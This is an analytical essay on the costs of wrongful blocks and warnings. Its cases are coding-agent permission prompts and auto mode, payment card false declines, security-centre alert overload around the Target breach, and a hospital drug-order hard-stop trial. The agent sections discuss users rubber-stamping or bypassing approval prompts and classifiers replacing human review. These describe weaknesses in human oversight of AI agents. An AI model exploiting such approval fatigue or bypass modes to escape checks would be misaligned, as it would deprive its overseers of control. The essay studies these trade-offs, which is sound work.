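For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee found it exhausting to read and approve each request. Another, who sometimes goes straight to bypass mode, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

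So prompts lead at least some people to use bypass mode, but the survey suggests other motives too. Most respondents (82.2%) were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 57.0% were more willing when they trusted the tool or its maker. Some (22.4%) refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they may have made it sound better than it was. Almost half (47.7%) believed they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Anthropic's testers.

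Trust is the main rival explanation. According to Resilient Cyber, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that new users let Claude Code auto-approve every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic attributes the increase to trust that builds gradually. In the same study, the time Claude Code spent working on its own rose steadily. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as likely reasons for that rise.

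Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. If they had only grown tired of supervising, we would expect them to interrupt less. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Fatigue may still have contributed, because tedious prompts may have made them switch. People who disliked the agent had probably quit long before their 750th session, so part of the increase may reflect who stayed.

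If prompts drive people to bypass mode, removing the prompts should bring some of those people back. Anthropic says this happened at Gusto, where permission fatigue had been pushing engineers towards bypass mode before the company adopted auto mode. Chad Kunsman, one of those engineers, told Vorwerck that he had wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risks. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories. Its usage figures date from before auto mode became the default, so they can't show whether fewer sessions now start in bypass mode.

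An experiment could test whether frequent prompts lead users to switch to bypass mode by randomly giving them more or fewer prompts for the same kind of work and counting how many switch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the user notices. Adding this to the experiment would also show whether frequent prompts reduce attention.

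People may not mind prompts before they have had to answer many of them. Yan asked a third group to set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested.

### Do fewer prompts increase output?

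Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). It doesn't say whom it compared them with or whether it adjusted for differences between the groups. Heavy users see the most prompts, so they have the most reason to adopt auto mode, and they would ship more pull requests anyway.

Selection of this kind could produce the entire 25%. Suppose heavy users ship 12 pull requests a month and light users ship 6, whichever mode they use. If two-thirds of the people in auto mode are heavy users but one-third of the others are, the two groups average 10 and 8 pull requests. People in auto mode then ship 25% more, even though auto mode has no effect. A fairer test would compare the change in each user's output after the switch with the change over the same period for similar users who switched later. Even then, a count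 of pull requests wouldn't show whether the extra work was useful.

Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Self-selection is less of a problem here, because the figure covers all use of Claude Code. But replacing prompts with a classifier will almost inevitably lengthen the time between interruptions, so the figure is weak evidence of how much more work gets done.

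The benefit of fewer prompts depends mainly on how quickly the user answers them. Suppose the agent used to work for 2 minutes between prompts and now works for 18. If the user answers in 10 seconds, the share of time the agent spends working rises from about 92% to 99%. If the user is busy elsewhere and takes five minutes to answer, it rises from 29% to 78%, so the agent gets nearly three times as much done.

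This may be why the most enthusiastic accounts come from people who leave agents running. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Under the old default, it would have stopped at the first prompt and waited for him until morning.

For users at their desks, cutting the number of prompts may save proportionally less time. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts and 120 seconds on 10, so 44% fewer prompts saved only about 16% of the time. The remaining decisions took longer on average because the model had removed the easy ones.

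Fewer prompts may save time without changing how many tasks succeed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them all together. On 112 routine tasks, agents needed fewer answers from the user but succeeded just as often, 99% of the time.

Some users of auto mode choose to keep certain prompts. Zhou reviews each comment himself when Claude examines a colleague's code. Kunsman goes back to checking every action when the agent works on production infrastructure, because a mistake there could do harm that far outweighs the time he would save.

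## Payment cards: declined purchases by genuine customers

A false decline occurs when a bank or merchant refuses a genuine cardholder's payment as suspected fraud. In 2015, the research firm Javelin estimated that US false declines came to about $118 billion a year and card fraud to about $9 billion. The $118 billion is the full price of the refused purchases, which is more than the resulting loss. Even so, this comparison is the best-known support for the claim that wrongful blocks cost more than the harm they are meant to prevent. If merchants make 20% on each sale and customers complete half the purchases another way, merchants lose about $11.8 billion. Javelin's estimate of the refused purchases also looks too high.

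### How a payment is refused and who pays for a mistake

When someone pays by card, the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, calculates a risk score from hundreds of details of the payment and sends it to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The issuer applies its own rules and approves or declines the payment. The merchant can also refuse the sale. No money has moved at this stage, because settlement typically follows one to three working days later, according to Stripe's *Credit card declines*.

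The issuer has to decide at once. In a case before the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, the bank Santander said that it can't hold a payment while it waits for the customer to confirm it, and can't put through a payment it has already declined. A customer who confirms a declined payment by replying to the bank's text message still has to make the payment again.

A false decline costs the merchant much more than the issuer. If a $100 purchase never goes through, a merchant with a 20% margin loses $20, while the issuer loses only the interchange fee that the merchant's bank would have paid it. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017), a study of payments at the Spanish bank BBVA, assumes a rate of 1.75%, which would make the fee $1.75. If the issuer approves a fraudulent payment and has to reimburse it, it loses the full $100. An issuer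 that considered only these two sums would break even at a fraud probability of about 1.7%, so it would refuse a payment that was 98% likely to be genuine. A merchant that had to bear the fraud itself would lose goods that cost it $80, so it would break even at a fraud probability of 20%.

The cardholder may lose money too. In another case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, the bank Monzo stopped a customer's payment for flights and blocked his account. An hour later, the flights cost over £400 more. The ombudsman accepted that Monzo's actions had caused the delay, but could hold the bank responsible only if it had acted incorrectly. A cardholder can therefore bear the cost of a false decline even when nobody disputes that the payment was genuine. Account freezes can be worse. *Accounts Often Frozen for Weeks on Fraud False Positives, Says CFPB* (Grant, 2024) reports that the US consumer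 finance regulator found that customers can struggle to get their money back after a bank freezes an account on suspicion.

### Where the $118 billion comes from

The estimate first appeared in Javelin's *Future Proofing Card Authorization* (2015), a paid report. Javelin surveyed 3,200 US consumers online in November 2014 and estimated that 15% of cardholders, or 33 million people, had a payment wrongly refused in the previous year. It then used the answers to calculate a national total.

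The figures appeared again in Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives* (2015), a white paper sponsored by Riskified. Riskified screens online orders for merchants and insures them against fraud on the orders it approves, so it benefits if merchants worry about false declines. Javelin says it kept complete control of the data and analysis, and its page for the original report lists no sponsor.

A bigger problem is that the numbers are hard to reconcile. The white paper estimates 127 million false declines a year, which makes the average refused purchase about $926. Yet about 60% of the affected cardholders reported less than $250 in refused purchases over the whole year. The other 40% would have to average at least $8,500 each to bring the total to $118 billion.

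Most of the excess seems to come from purchases in shops. Javelin puts false declines at 2.7% of the $4.06 trillion that Americans spent in shops, or about $110 billion. Its percentages for online and mobile sales give only about $9 billion. Given Javelin's split of declines between shops and online, the average refused purchase would be about $1,500 in a shop and $190 online. If the average were $190 everywhere, the total would be about $24 billion. The white paper lists the data behind the estimate (survey answers, census data and sales forecasts) but doesn't show the calculation.

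The survey also relies on cardholders knowing why a payment failed. Hay and Saywell (2024) found in *Declined card transactions* that 10% of domestic and 18% of cross-border online card payments in the UK and the European Economic Area are declined, together worth €60 billion a year. Only one of their four categories of reasons for declines concerns risk. The others include technical faults and valid business reasons, which a customer could easily mistake for suspicion of fraud.

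### Later estimates

Newer figures conflict. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018) reports that Javelin's follow-up found false declines affected 6.7% of consumers in 2017, less than half the earlier 15%. Part of the fall may be due to counting all consumers instead of only cardholders. But The Paypers reports that another research firm, Aite, put US false declines at $264 billion in 2016, more than twice Javelin's total for 2014.

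Estimates for online sales also differ. TechRound reports that Oxford Economics, in research for the payments company Checkout.com, put US losses from false declines at $15 billion in 2019. A Datos Insights report published on a Visa website estimates that merchants wrongly decline 1.51% of e-commerce sales by value and that this will cost them nearly $265 billion in revenue by 2027. It expects net fraud losses of $43 billion, so the ratio of lost revenue to fraud losses is about 6 to 1, compared with Javelin's 13 to 1.

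Companies that sell research or services to banks and merchants produced or paid for all of these estimates, and none comes from a central bank or regulator.

### From refused sales to lost profit

Even if Javelin's total is right, merchants lost less than $118 billion, because they kept the unsold goods. The table shows how two assumptions change the comparison with $9 billion of fraud.

| | Amount | Ratio to fraud |
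|---|---|---|
| Value of refused purchases | $118 billion | 13.1 |
| Profit on those purchases at a 20% margin | $23.6 billion | 2.6 |
| Profit lost if customers complete half of them another way | $11.8 billion | 1.3 |

The result is sensitive to the second assumption. If customers completed 62% of the purchases instead of 50%, the lost profit would equal the fraud. The true share could well be that high, since American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* notes that many cardholders keep trying other cards until one works. Others buy the same thing from another shop, so a competitor gains the sale that the first merchant loses. Adding up every merchant's losses therefore overstates the loss to merchants as a group.

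The fraud figure needs a similar correction. If the $9 billion is the retail price of what thieves bought, the goods cost merchants about $7.2 billion at the same 20% margin. The ratio would then be 1.6 instead of 1.3.

### What the fraud figure leaves out

Javelin's white paper gives inconsistent figures for fraud. It puts existing-card fraud at $9 billion in 2014, but online fraud at $9 billion and fraud in shops at $6 billion in 2013, a total of $15 billion. The Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Reach $21.84 Billion in 2015* implies losses of about $18 billion worldwide in 2014, so $9 billion is the more plausible figure for the US alone.

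More importantly, the $9 billion covers only the fraud that got through. Declines are meant to stop fraud, but the comparison leaves out the fraud they stopped. It can even make a better system look worse. If a bank halved the fraud that got through without making more false declines, the ratio would double from 13 to 26. A bank that approved every payment would have a ratio of zero, however much fraud it let through.

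A fairer comparison is between false declines and the fraud that the same checks prevented. Verifi's *Authentication Dead-ends* reports $8.6 billion in false declines and $6.5 billion in prevented fraud. If the $8.6 billion is also the value of sales, the lost profit at a 20% margin would be about $1.7 billion, far less than the fraud prevented. Verifi, which sells services to merchants, concludes that false declines cost about $2 billion more than fraud.

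### Do customers leave after a false decline?

Lost future business could add to the cost. According to *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says*, Digital Transactions' article on the original Javelin report, 39% of cardholders stopped using the card after a false decline and another 25% used it less. The white paper reports that 32% stopped buying from the merchant and 26% bought less.

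The financial loss from shoppers abandoning a merchant might be modest. Javelin estimates that 11 million shoppers did so, and that people who had online purchases refused were trying to spend an average of $723 a year online. If each shopper would have spent that much with the merchant they left, the lost profit would be about $1.6 billion a year at a 20% margin, or $4.8 billion over three years. The $723 could be too high for an online shop, because people spread their spending across many sites, and too low for a supermarket. Much of the money would again go to competitors.

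People may also exaggerate how strongly they reacted. PYMNTS's *Perceptions Of Credit Card Frictions Critical For Merchants* reports another survey, in which only 13.7% of consumers said that a declined payment worsened their view of the merchant, and 13.5% said so about the bank. The surveys asked different questions, but it would be odd for a third of customers to abandon a merchant if only a seventh thought worse of it. Most of the consumers in the PYMNTS survey who hadn't received a verification prompt would have liked one.

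Records of what cardholders did are better evidence. *False Dichotomy* (Davie, 2020) reports on a study of 20 million US debit cardholders by the payments company Fiserv. The study found that about 20% stopped using a card after more than one false decline within six months. Average monthly spending per card fell by 15% over the six months after the last decline. Davie works for Fiserv, which sells fraud-detection services to banks.

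The declines may not have caused all of this. American Banker reports that cards with two or more false declines had an average monthly spend of about $2,100, compared with $850 for cards with none. Heavy use gives a card more chances of a false decline. So does a burst of unusual spending, such as during a holiday, and spending would fall afterward anyway. Some people also stop using a card for unrelated reasons, so the 20% needs to be compared with the share of people without a false decline who stopped. A fairer study would compare people with similar spending histories and risk scores, some just above the issuer's threshold for refusing a payment and others just below it.

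The loss to the issuer is also small if the customer keeps the card. A 15% fall from $2,100 in monthly spending is $315, which would cost the issuer about $5.50 a month in interchange at 1.75%, or $33 over six months. One large fraud could cost more than that. The issuer would lose more if the customer left, especially if they also moved a current account or a mortgage.

Fraud also drives customers away. Digital Transactions reports that 45% of fraud victims in Javelin's research stop using the card and half use it less. False declines affected more people, but on Javelin's figures only about three times as many people abandoned a card after a false decline as after fraud, not 13 times as many. Some fraud victims may have stopped using the old card because the bank replaced it.

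*Banks that identify fraudsters increase loyalty, retain more defrauded customers* (Roddel, 2025) describes a study by Vamsi Kanuri and colleagues of 422,953 customers of a large US bank over five years. When the bank couldn't identify the fraudster, victims were 40% more likely to leave than customers who had never experienced fraud. When it could, they were 62% less likely to leave. The study covers online financial fraud, not false declines, so it doesn't show whether a bank could keep more customers by handling false declines better. It does show that banks can also lose customers when they fail to stop fraud, so preventing fraud may help keep them.

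### The BBVA study

Wedge and colleagues tested whether a bank could reduce false positives without missing more fraud. BBVA gave them about 900 million card transactions from roughly three years, along with fraud reports. They matched 111,897 of the transactions to reported fraud.

BBVA's existing system assessed each payment mainly by its own details, such as the amount and the type of terminal. The new model also used the card's history, such as the average time between purchases, the usual hour of day and the number of different merchants. A 3 a.m. purchase that would be unusual for some cardholders is normal for a nurse on night shifts. Software automatically generated more than 200 such measures, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned to detect fraud from them.

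The researchers tested the model on 1.85 million transactions not used in its training. They first set it to catch at least 89% of frauds, whatever their size. They then retuned it by multiplying each payment's fraud score by the payment amount, to give large payments more weight.

| | Existing system | New model, first version | New model, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments flagged | 289,124 | 53,592 | 133,254 |
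| Frauds missed | 4,741 | 5,247 | 4,729 |
| Cost of false positives | €319,000 | €39,000 | €184,000 |
| Cost of missed fraud | €125,000 | €639,000 | €72,000 |
| Total cost | €445,000 | €678,000 | €255,000 |

The first version reduced false positives by 81% but would have cost the bank more than the existing system, because the average fraud it missed was worth €122 instead of €26. It missed only about 500 more frauds. The retuned version reduced false positives by only 54% but saved about €190,000.

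The estimated saving depends on what customers do after a decline. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half the refused purchases would go through on a second try and that the bank would lose 1.75% of the value of the rest. About €136,000 of the saving came from fewer false positives and €54,000 from less missed fraud. The total would have been only the €54,000 if every second try had succeeded, and about €325,000 if none had.

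These figures cover only the bank's costs. At the assumed rates, the existing system wrongly flagged payments worth about €36.5 million. If merchants lost half of those sales and had a 20% margin, they would have lost about €3.7 million in profit, more than 11 times what the bank lost. The retuned model would have saved them about €1.6 million. BBVA's own saving was €190,000, so it would have had little financial reason to count the merchants' savings.

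On a rough estimate, the existing system's blocks appear to have been worth their cost to the bank. A simpler model tested on the same payments missed €819,000 of fraud, while the existing system missed €125,000. The existing system must therefore have caught at least €694,000 of fraud, more than twice the estimated €319,000 that its false positives cost the bank. If the merchants' lost profit is included, the false positives cost about €4 million, and the blocks were worthwhile only if the system caught more fraud than that.

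The test used only transactions from cards with at least one fraud, so about 2.3% of them were fraudulent, compared with about 0.012% of the full dataset. The retuned model flagged about 7% of genuine payments in the test. If it did the same across all of BBVA's payments, it would flag roughly 670 genuine payments for every fraud it caught. A bank would have to set a much stricter threshold, and the 54% reduction might not hold at that threshold. The comparison may also favour the new model, because the researchers retuned it by payment size but left the existing system's scores unchanged.

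In 2017, Wedge and colleagues said their next steps were to run a test on live payments and measure the effect on customer retention. The results in the conference version (Wedge 2018) still came from past transactions. BBVA (2018) reports that its own researchers consistently reproduced the reduction in false positives using additional data, but doesn't report how many more customers kept using their cards.

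## Security operations centres: more alerts than analysts can read

A security operations centre, or SOC, is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Most of its tools raise alerts and leave the decision to an analyst, so a false alert doesn't stop anyone's work. But it takes up the analyst's time, and an analyst with too many alerts may never get to the real one. A detector that misses a few attacks can therefore prevent more harm than one that misses none, if it raises far fewer false alerts. The theft of 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target in 2013 is a well-known case of ignored alerts, but there is only weak evidence that overload was the cause.

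### From detection to decision

A typical SOC runs intrusion detection systems, which compare network traffic with known attack patterns, called signatures. Another program combines their alerts with logs from other machines and raises an alert when several signs together suggest an attack. An analyst then has to find out whether the attack is real. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic describe analysts who investigated heavy traffic from a customer's network to another company and eventually learned that the customer had just bought that company.

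A SOC can let suspicious activity continue while an analyst investigates, whereas a card issuer must decide at once. A false alert therefore takes up little more than the analyst's time, but a real attack continues until somebody reads the alert and acts on it. Some SOCs can't act on an alert themselves, because they watch other companies' networks and only have authority to notify the customer.

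### Why a lower catch rate can prevent more harm

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real, and the team has time to read 400. If the analysts pick alerts at random, they will find four of the real ones on average. A second detector misses one of the 10 real events but raises only 390 false alerts, so the team can read all 399 of its alerts and find the other nine.

| | First detector | Second detector |
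|---|---|---|
| Real events that raise an alert | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alerts | 990 | 390 |
| Alerts the team can read | 400 of 1,000 | 399 of 399 |
| Real events found | 4 | 9 |

The second detector catches 90% of attacks and the first catches 100%, but the team finds more than twice as many attacks with the second. To find nine with the first detector, the team would have to read 900 alerts a day, which would take more than twice the staff. Even if the second detector missed half the attacks, the team would still find slightly more than with the first, because it would find all five that the detector caught.

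This result assumes that the analysts choose alerts at random. If the first detector ranked its alerts well enough to put all 10 real ones among the top 400, the team would find all 10, and the second detector would be worse in practice too. Real teams do some ranking. In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they used severity ratings to process alerts.

A safeguard that blocks an agent's action works whether or not anyone reads the alert, so it isn't limited by how many alerts people can read. That limit does matter when a person has to judge each case, as with the permission prompts that agent users approve by reflex, or when a company lets its agents act freely and reviews suspicious actions afterwards.

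### How many alerts there are

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC that protects a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The SOC logged them over four years, at about 79,000 a day. In slides on the study, Yang (2024) counts 227 reports of true attacks there, but over 20 years. Even if all 227 had come from the same four years, there would have been only about one for every 500,000 alerts. The share of alerts that were real could be higher, since one attack can set off many alerts.

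Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, whose workloads varied widely. Of these, 45% received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Those who received more than 100,000 worked at large organisations with fewer than 20 analysts. Even if all those analysts worked an eight-hour shift every day and only read alerts, they would have less than six seconds for each one, so software has to discard or combine most alerts before anyone sees them.

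Surveys by companies that sell security tools also report overload. According to Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams*, practitioners told Vectra, which sells threat detection, that false positives from their tools were causing burnout and letting real threats through. Security Magazine reports that in Orca Security's 2022 cloud security survey, 79% of respondents had more than 500 alerts open each day and 62% said alert fatigue had contributed to staff leaving. Both vendors benefit if customers are unhappy with the tools they have. A count of open alerts also doesn't measure how many real attacks the analysts missed.

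### What analysts mean by a false positive

The title *99% False Positives* comes from one analyst's remark, not a measurement. He said that 99% of his team's alarms were false but that they still had to look at them. In the survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. One practitioner reported that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200, so 99% and 75% of their investigated alerts were false.

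Alahmadi and colleagues then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK, and found that "false positive" covered at least two things. A false alarm is an alert raised when nothing relevant to security has happened. In a benign trigger, the detector correctly flags what it was built to flag, but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has decided to live with it. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another kept receiving alerts about outdated versions of Java, a common software platform. The alerts were accurate, but many customers kept using the outdated versions.

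Some alerts are hard to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table of records, and attackers try to insert it into websites. Every sale set off the alert for such an attack. The signature matched the words it was written to match, but there was no attack. The SOC couldn't switch the signature off because it might catch a real attack.

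Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most so-called false positives are benign triggers. They base this on interviews, especially with one experienced incident responder, and didn't count alarms of each kind. They also recruited through their own contacts and the participants' managers, so the seven SOCs may not be typical. Still, the distinction may help explain a contradiction with an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, which found that SOC staff didn't consider false positives a major problem. Staff who don't count benign triggers as false positives could say this and still have far too many alerts.

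### Labels for agents' actions

The same distinction is useful for labelling an agent's blocked actions, because different mistakes need different fixes. The agent examples in this table are invented.

| Cause of the warning or block | In a SOC | With an agent | Wrongful block? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misreads the activity | A furniture sale looks like a database attack | A harmless test looks like a deletion because of its file name | Yes | Improve the detector |
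| The detector lacks context | Nobody has told the SOC about a new tool | The agent uploads code to a company server that isn't on the trusted list | Yes | Add the missing fact |
| The risk is real but the owner accepts it | A customer keeps an outdated version of Java | The user wants to turn off a security check to meet a deadline | No | Let someone with authority decide |

A user whose upload is blocked loses the same time whether the classifier misread the command or the server was missing from its trusted list. An estimate of the time lost to wrongful blocks should therefore include both. But only the misreading calls for retraining the classifier. If the server was missing from the list, adding it is safer than retraining, because uploads to other unlisted servers stay blocked.

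In the third row, the user would probably complain of a false positive, but the action isn't harmless. Counting the block as wrongful would understate the safeguard's accuracy, while counting every block that matched a rule as correct would overstate it and benefit vendors that write broad rules. Alahmadi and colleagues want vendors and researchers to distinguish between false alarms and benign triggers when evaluating tools. A safeguard's developer could do the same for blocks, as long as it also published the total.

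The labels may be unreliable. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of one SOC assessed real alarms from their own workplace. They judged correctly whether an alarm indicated a security problem in 83% of cases, but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is small. If reviewers of an agent's blocked actions were also right 83% of the time, for both rightful and wrongful blocks, they would label only about 73% of blocks wrongful when the true share was 85%.

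At this error rate, the team in the earlier example, using the second detector, would recognise only seven or eight of the nine real events. They would also mistake about 66 of the 390 false alerts for real attacks.

Not every SOC has a reason to reduce false alerts. Interviewees at SOCs that serve other organisations told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts passed on almost anything suspicious because they feared looking incompetent or being fined. The customer then has to check the alerts, much as merchants bear most of the cost of a bank's false declines.

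### The warnings at Target

*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, gives the most complete timeline of the breach. The staff compiled it from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation. The two security products that matter most are Symantec's antivirus software and a newer FireEye system that looked for malicious programs.

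| Date in 2013 | The attack | Warnings and responses |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network | |
| 15–28 November | They install malicious software on a small number of tills | Around 28 November, Symantec's software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Most tills are now infected, and the attackers install software to send the stolen data out | FireEye's system raises urgent alerts about the same server |
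| 2–3 December | They update that software twice, and data begins to leave | FireEye's system raises more alerts |
| 12 December | | The Justice Department warns Target of suspicious card activity |
| 15 December | | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

Target's security team in Bangalore received the FireEye alerts on 30 November and passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation that drew on more than 10 former Target employees and eight other people (MPR News, *How Target blew the data breach*, 2014). Headquarters didn't respond. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, quotes Businessweek's judgement that the alerts of 30 November and 2 December should have been "impossible to miss" and came before any card data had left the network. That timing is more certain for the first alerts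 than for the later ones, because the Senate staff report dates the first transfers to 2 December and places that day's update just before midnight, when data may already have been leaving.

FireEye's system could also have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* attributes this to two people who had audited the system's role and spoken to Businessweek. Two outside security experts quoted in the article said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also switched it off, because it was known for wrongly identifying data as malicious and could halt email and web traffic. If Target had the same reason, wrongful blocks contributed to the breach by leading the company to replace an automatic block with an alert, which helped only if somebody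 acted on it. Nobody at Target confirmed that reason in the article or at the Senate hearing.

### Was overload the cause?

The argument that Target's analysts were overloaded comes mainly from the same two experts. They thought Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day, and pointed out that this one had only the generic label "malware.binary", which gave an analyst little reason to pick it out. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff said only that it was "possible" that Target's team took the alert for a false positive. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press' *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014), a Target spokeswoman emphasised the "vast number of technical events" that the company logged each week.

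Testimony from Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, makes overload a less convincing explanation. He says in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), that Target logged more than a billion activities a day, but software narrowed these to a few hundred for the SOC. Analysts then opened dozens of cases daily. If each of 300 events took 10 minutes to review, they would take 50 hours in total, which seven analysts could handle in one shift. Mulligan doesn't say how many analysts Target had.

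He also testified that some of the intruders' activity had reached the SOC and that its staff had evaluated it. Target's spokeswoman told reporters that the team had decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If that activity included the FireEye alerts, the staff read the warning and misjudged it. Target didn't specify which activity it meant, and it was facing lawsuits when it made these statements.

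False alerts could still have caused a misjudgement. If nearly every earlier "malware.binary" alert had turned out to be harmless, an analyst could reasonably have expected the next one to be harmless too. More analysts would help a team that has no time to read its alerts, but they wouldn't help much if the team reads the alerts and no longer believes them. That team would need a more accurate detector, or alerts with enough detail to tell a serious one from the rest. To find out which problem Target had, an investigator would need the SOC's records of how many similar alerts it received and what it did with them.

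In hindsight, leaving automatic deletion off looks expensive. Target recorded $61 million in breach costs for the fourth quarter of 2013, and Senator Claire McCaskill put the cost to banks and credit unions at about $200 million. If a retailer expected one such breach every 100 years and automatic deletion would reliably prevent it, that protection would justify up to $2.6 million a year in losses from halted email and other disruption. Counting only the retailer's own losses from a breach, the limit would be about $0.6 million, though card networks can shift some of the banks' costs back to a merchant that broke their security rules. Deletion might also have failed at Target, since the attackers were already in the network and could have tried again with a version of their malware that FireEye's system didn't recognise.

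## A hospital order block tested in a randomised trial

Target's security team had switched off an automatic block and relied on alerts instead. In 2006, two hospitals in Philadelphia did the reverse for half of their prescribers, chosen at random, by blocking orders that combined two drugs known to be dangerous together. The block stopped far more of these orders than the usual phone call from a pharmacist did. But four patients went without a drug they needed or received it late, and the university's ethics board ended the trial early.

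### Warnings and hard stops

When clinicians order drugs by computer, software checks each order for problems such as a wrong dose or a harmful combination. If it finds one, it usually shows a soft stop, which is a warning the clinician can dismiss. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as one where the clinician either can't place the order or needs someone else to override the block. For AI agents, a permission prompt that the user can click through resembles a soft stop, and a denial that only an administrator can lift resembles a hard stop.

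The case for hard stops is that clinicians ignore most warnings. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, an article on the review by Powers and colleagues, reports that clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of alerts. But a mistaken hard stop delays the drug until somebody lifts the stop.

### How the trial worked

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) reported the trial in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, published in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*. The block applied only to orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some kept prescribing them.

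The researchers randomised 1,981 clinicians and analysed 1,971 of them, nearly all doctors in training. In one group, a pop-up blocked the order with a message describing the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. The control group saw no pop-up and got the usual phone call.

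The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. For the control group, the ten minutes began when the pop-up would have appeared. The table combines figures from Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, and from HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a trade report on the trial.

| | Block | Pharmacist's call |
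|---|---|---|
| Clinicians analysed | 985 | 986 |
| Orders for either drug | 4,203 | 4,623 |
| Clinicians who triggered an alert, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, even though a few dozen clinicians produced all the alerts. Clinicians reordered after 42.8% of alerts in the block group, about half the 86.5% in the other group. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians in the block group were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds, so it makes the difference sound larger than it is.

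The ten-minute limit may also favour the block. A pop-up appears at once, but a pharmacist might take more than ten minutes to phone. If the clinician then cancelled the order, that cancellation would not count in the control group's results.

The block worked best in the first three months. Its effect then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the effect had begun to wear off. Clinicians may also have learned to avoid the combination when they didn't need it, so that a growing share of the remaining orders were deliberate. In that case, the falling success rate would partly reflect the block's earlier success. False excuses can't explain much of the decline, because clinicians gave the pneumonia reason for only seven alerts in the whole trial.

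### The four patients

The researchers checked every month for delays in giving the antibiotic to patients who needed it and for warfarin treatment that had been stopped by accident. They found four cases in the block group. One patient got the antibiotic three days late. A critically ill patient who needed it to prevent an infection never got it. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

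The wording of the pop-up may have contributed to the warfarin delays. It directed clinicians with an urgent need for the antibiotic to the pharmacy. But its only instruction to clinicians ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic was to stop the antibiotic first, with no alternative for patients who needed both drugs.

None of the four patients came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the organisation that runs the hospitals. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The ethics board nevertheless judged the delays serious enough to end the trial on 13 February 2007, about three weeks early. The board had originally been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It agreed to the trial only on condition that the researchers checked the results each month, and these checks revealed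 the four cases.

The main measure of success couldn't have revealed them. If a clinician accepted the refusal and the patient then went three days without a necessary drug, the outcome would still count as a desired response, because nobody had reordered the drug within ten minutes. The block was effective because it stopped clinicians who would have ignored a warning, but some of those clinicians had good reasons to continue.

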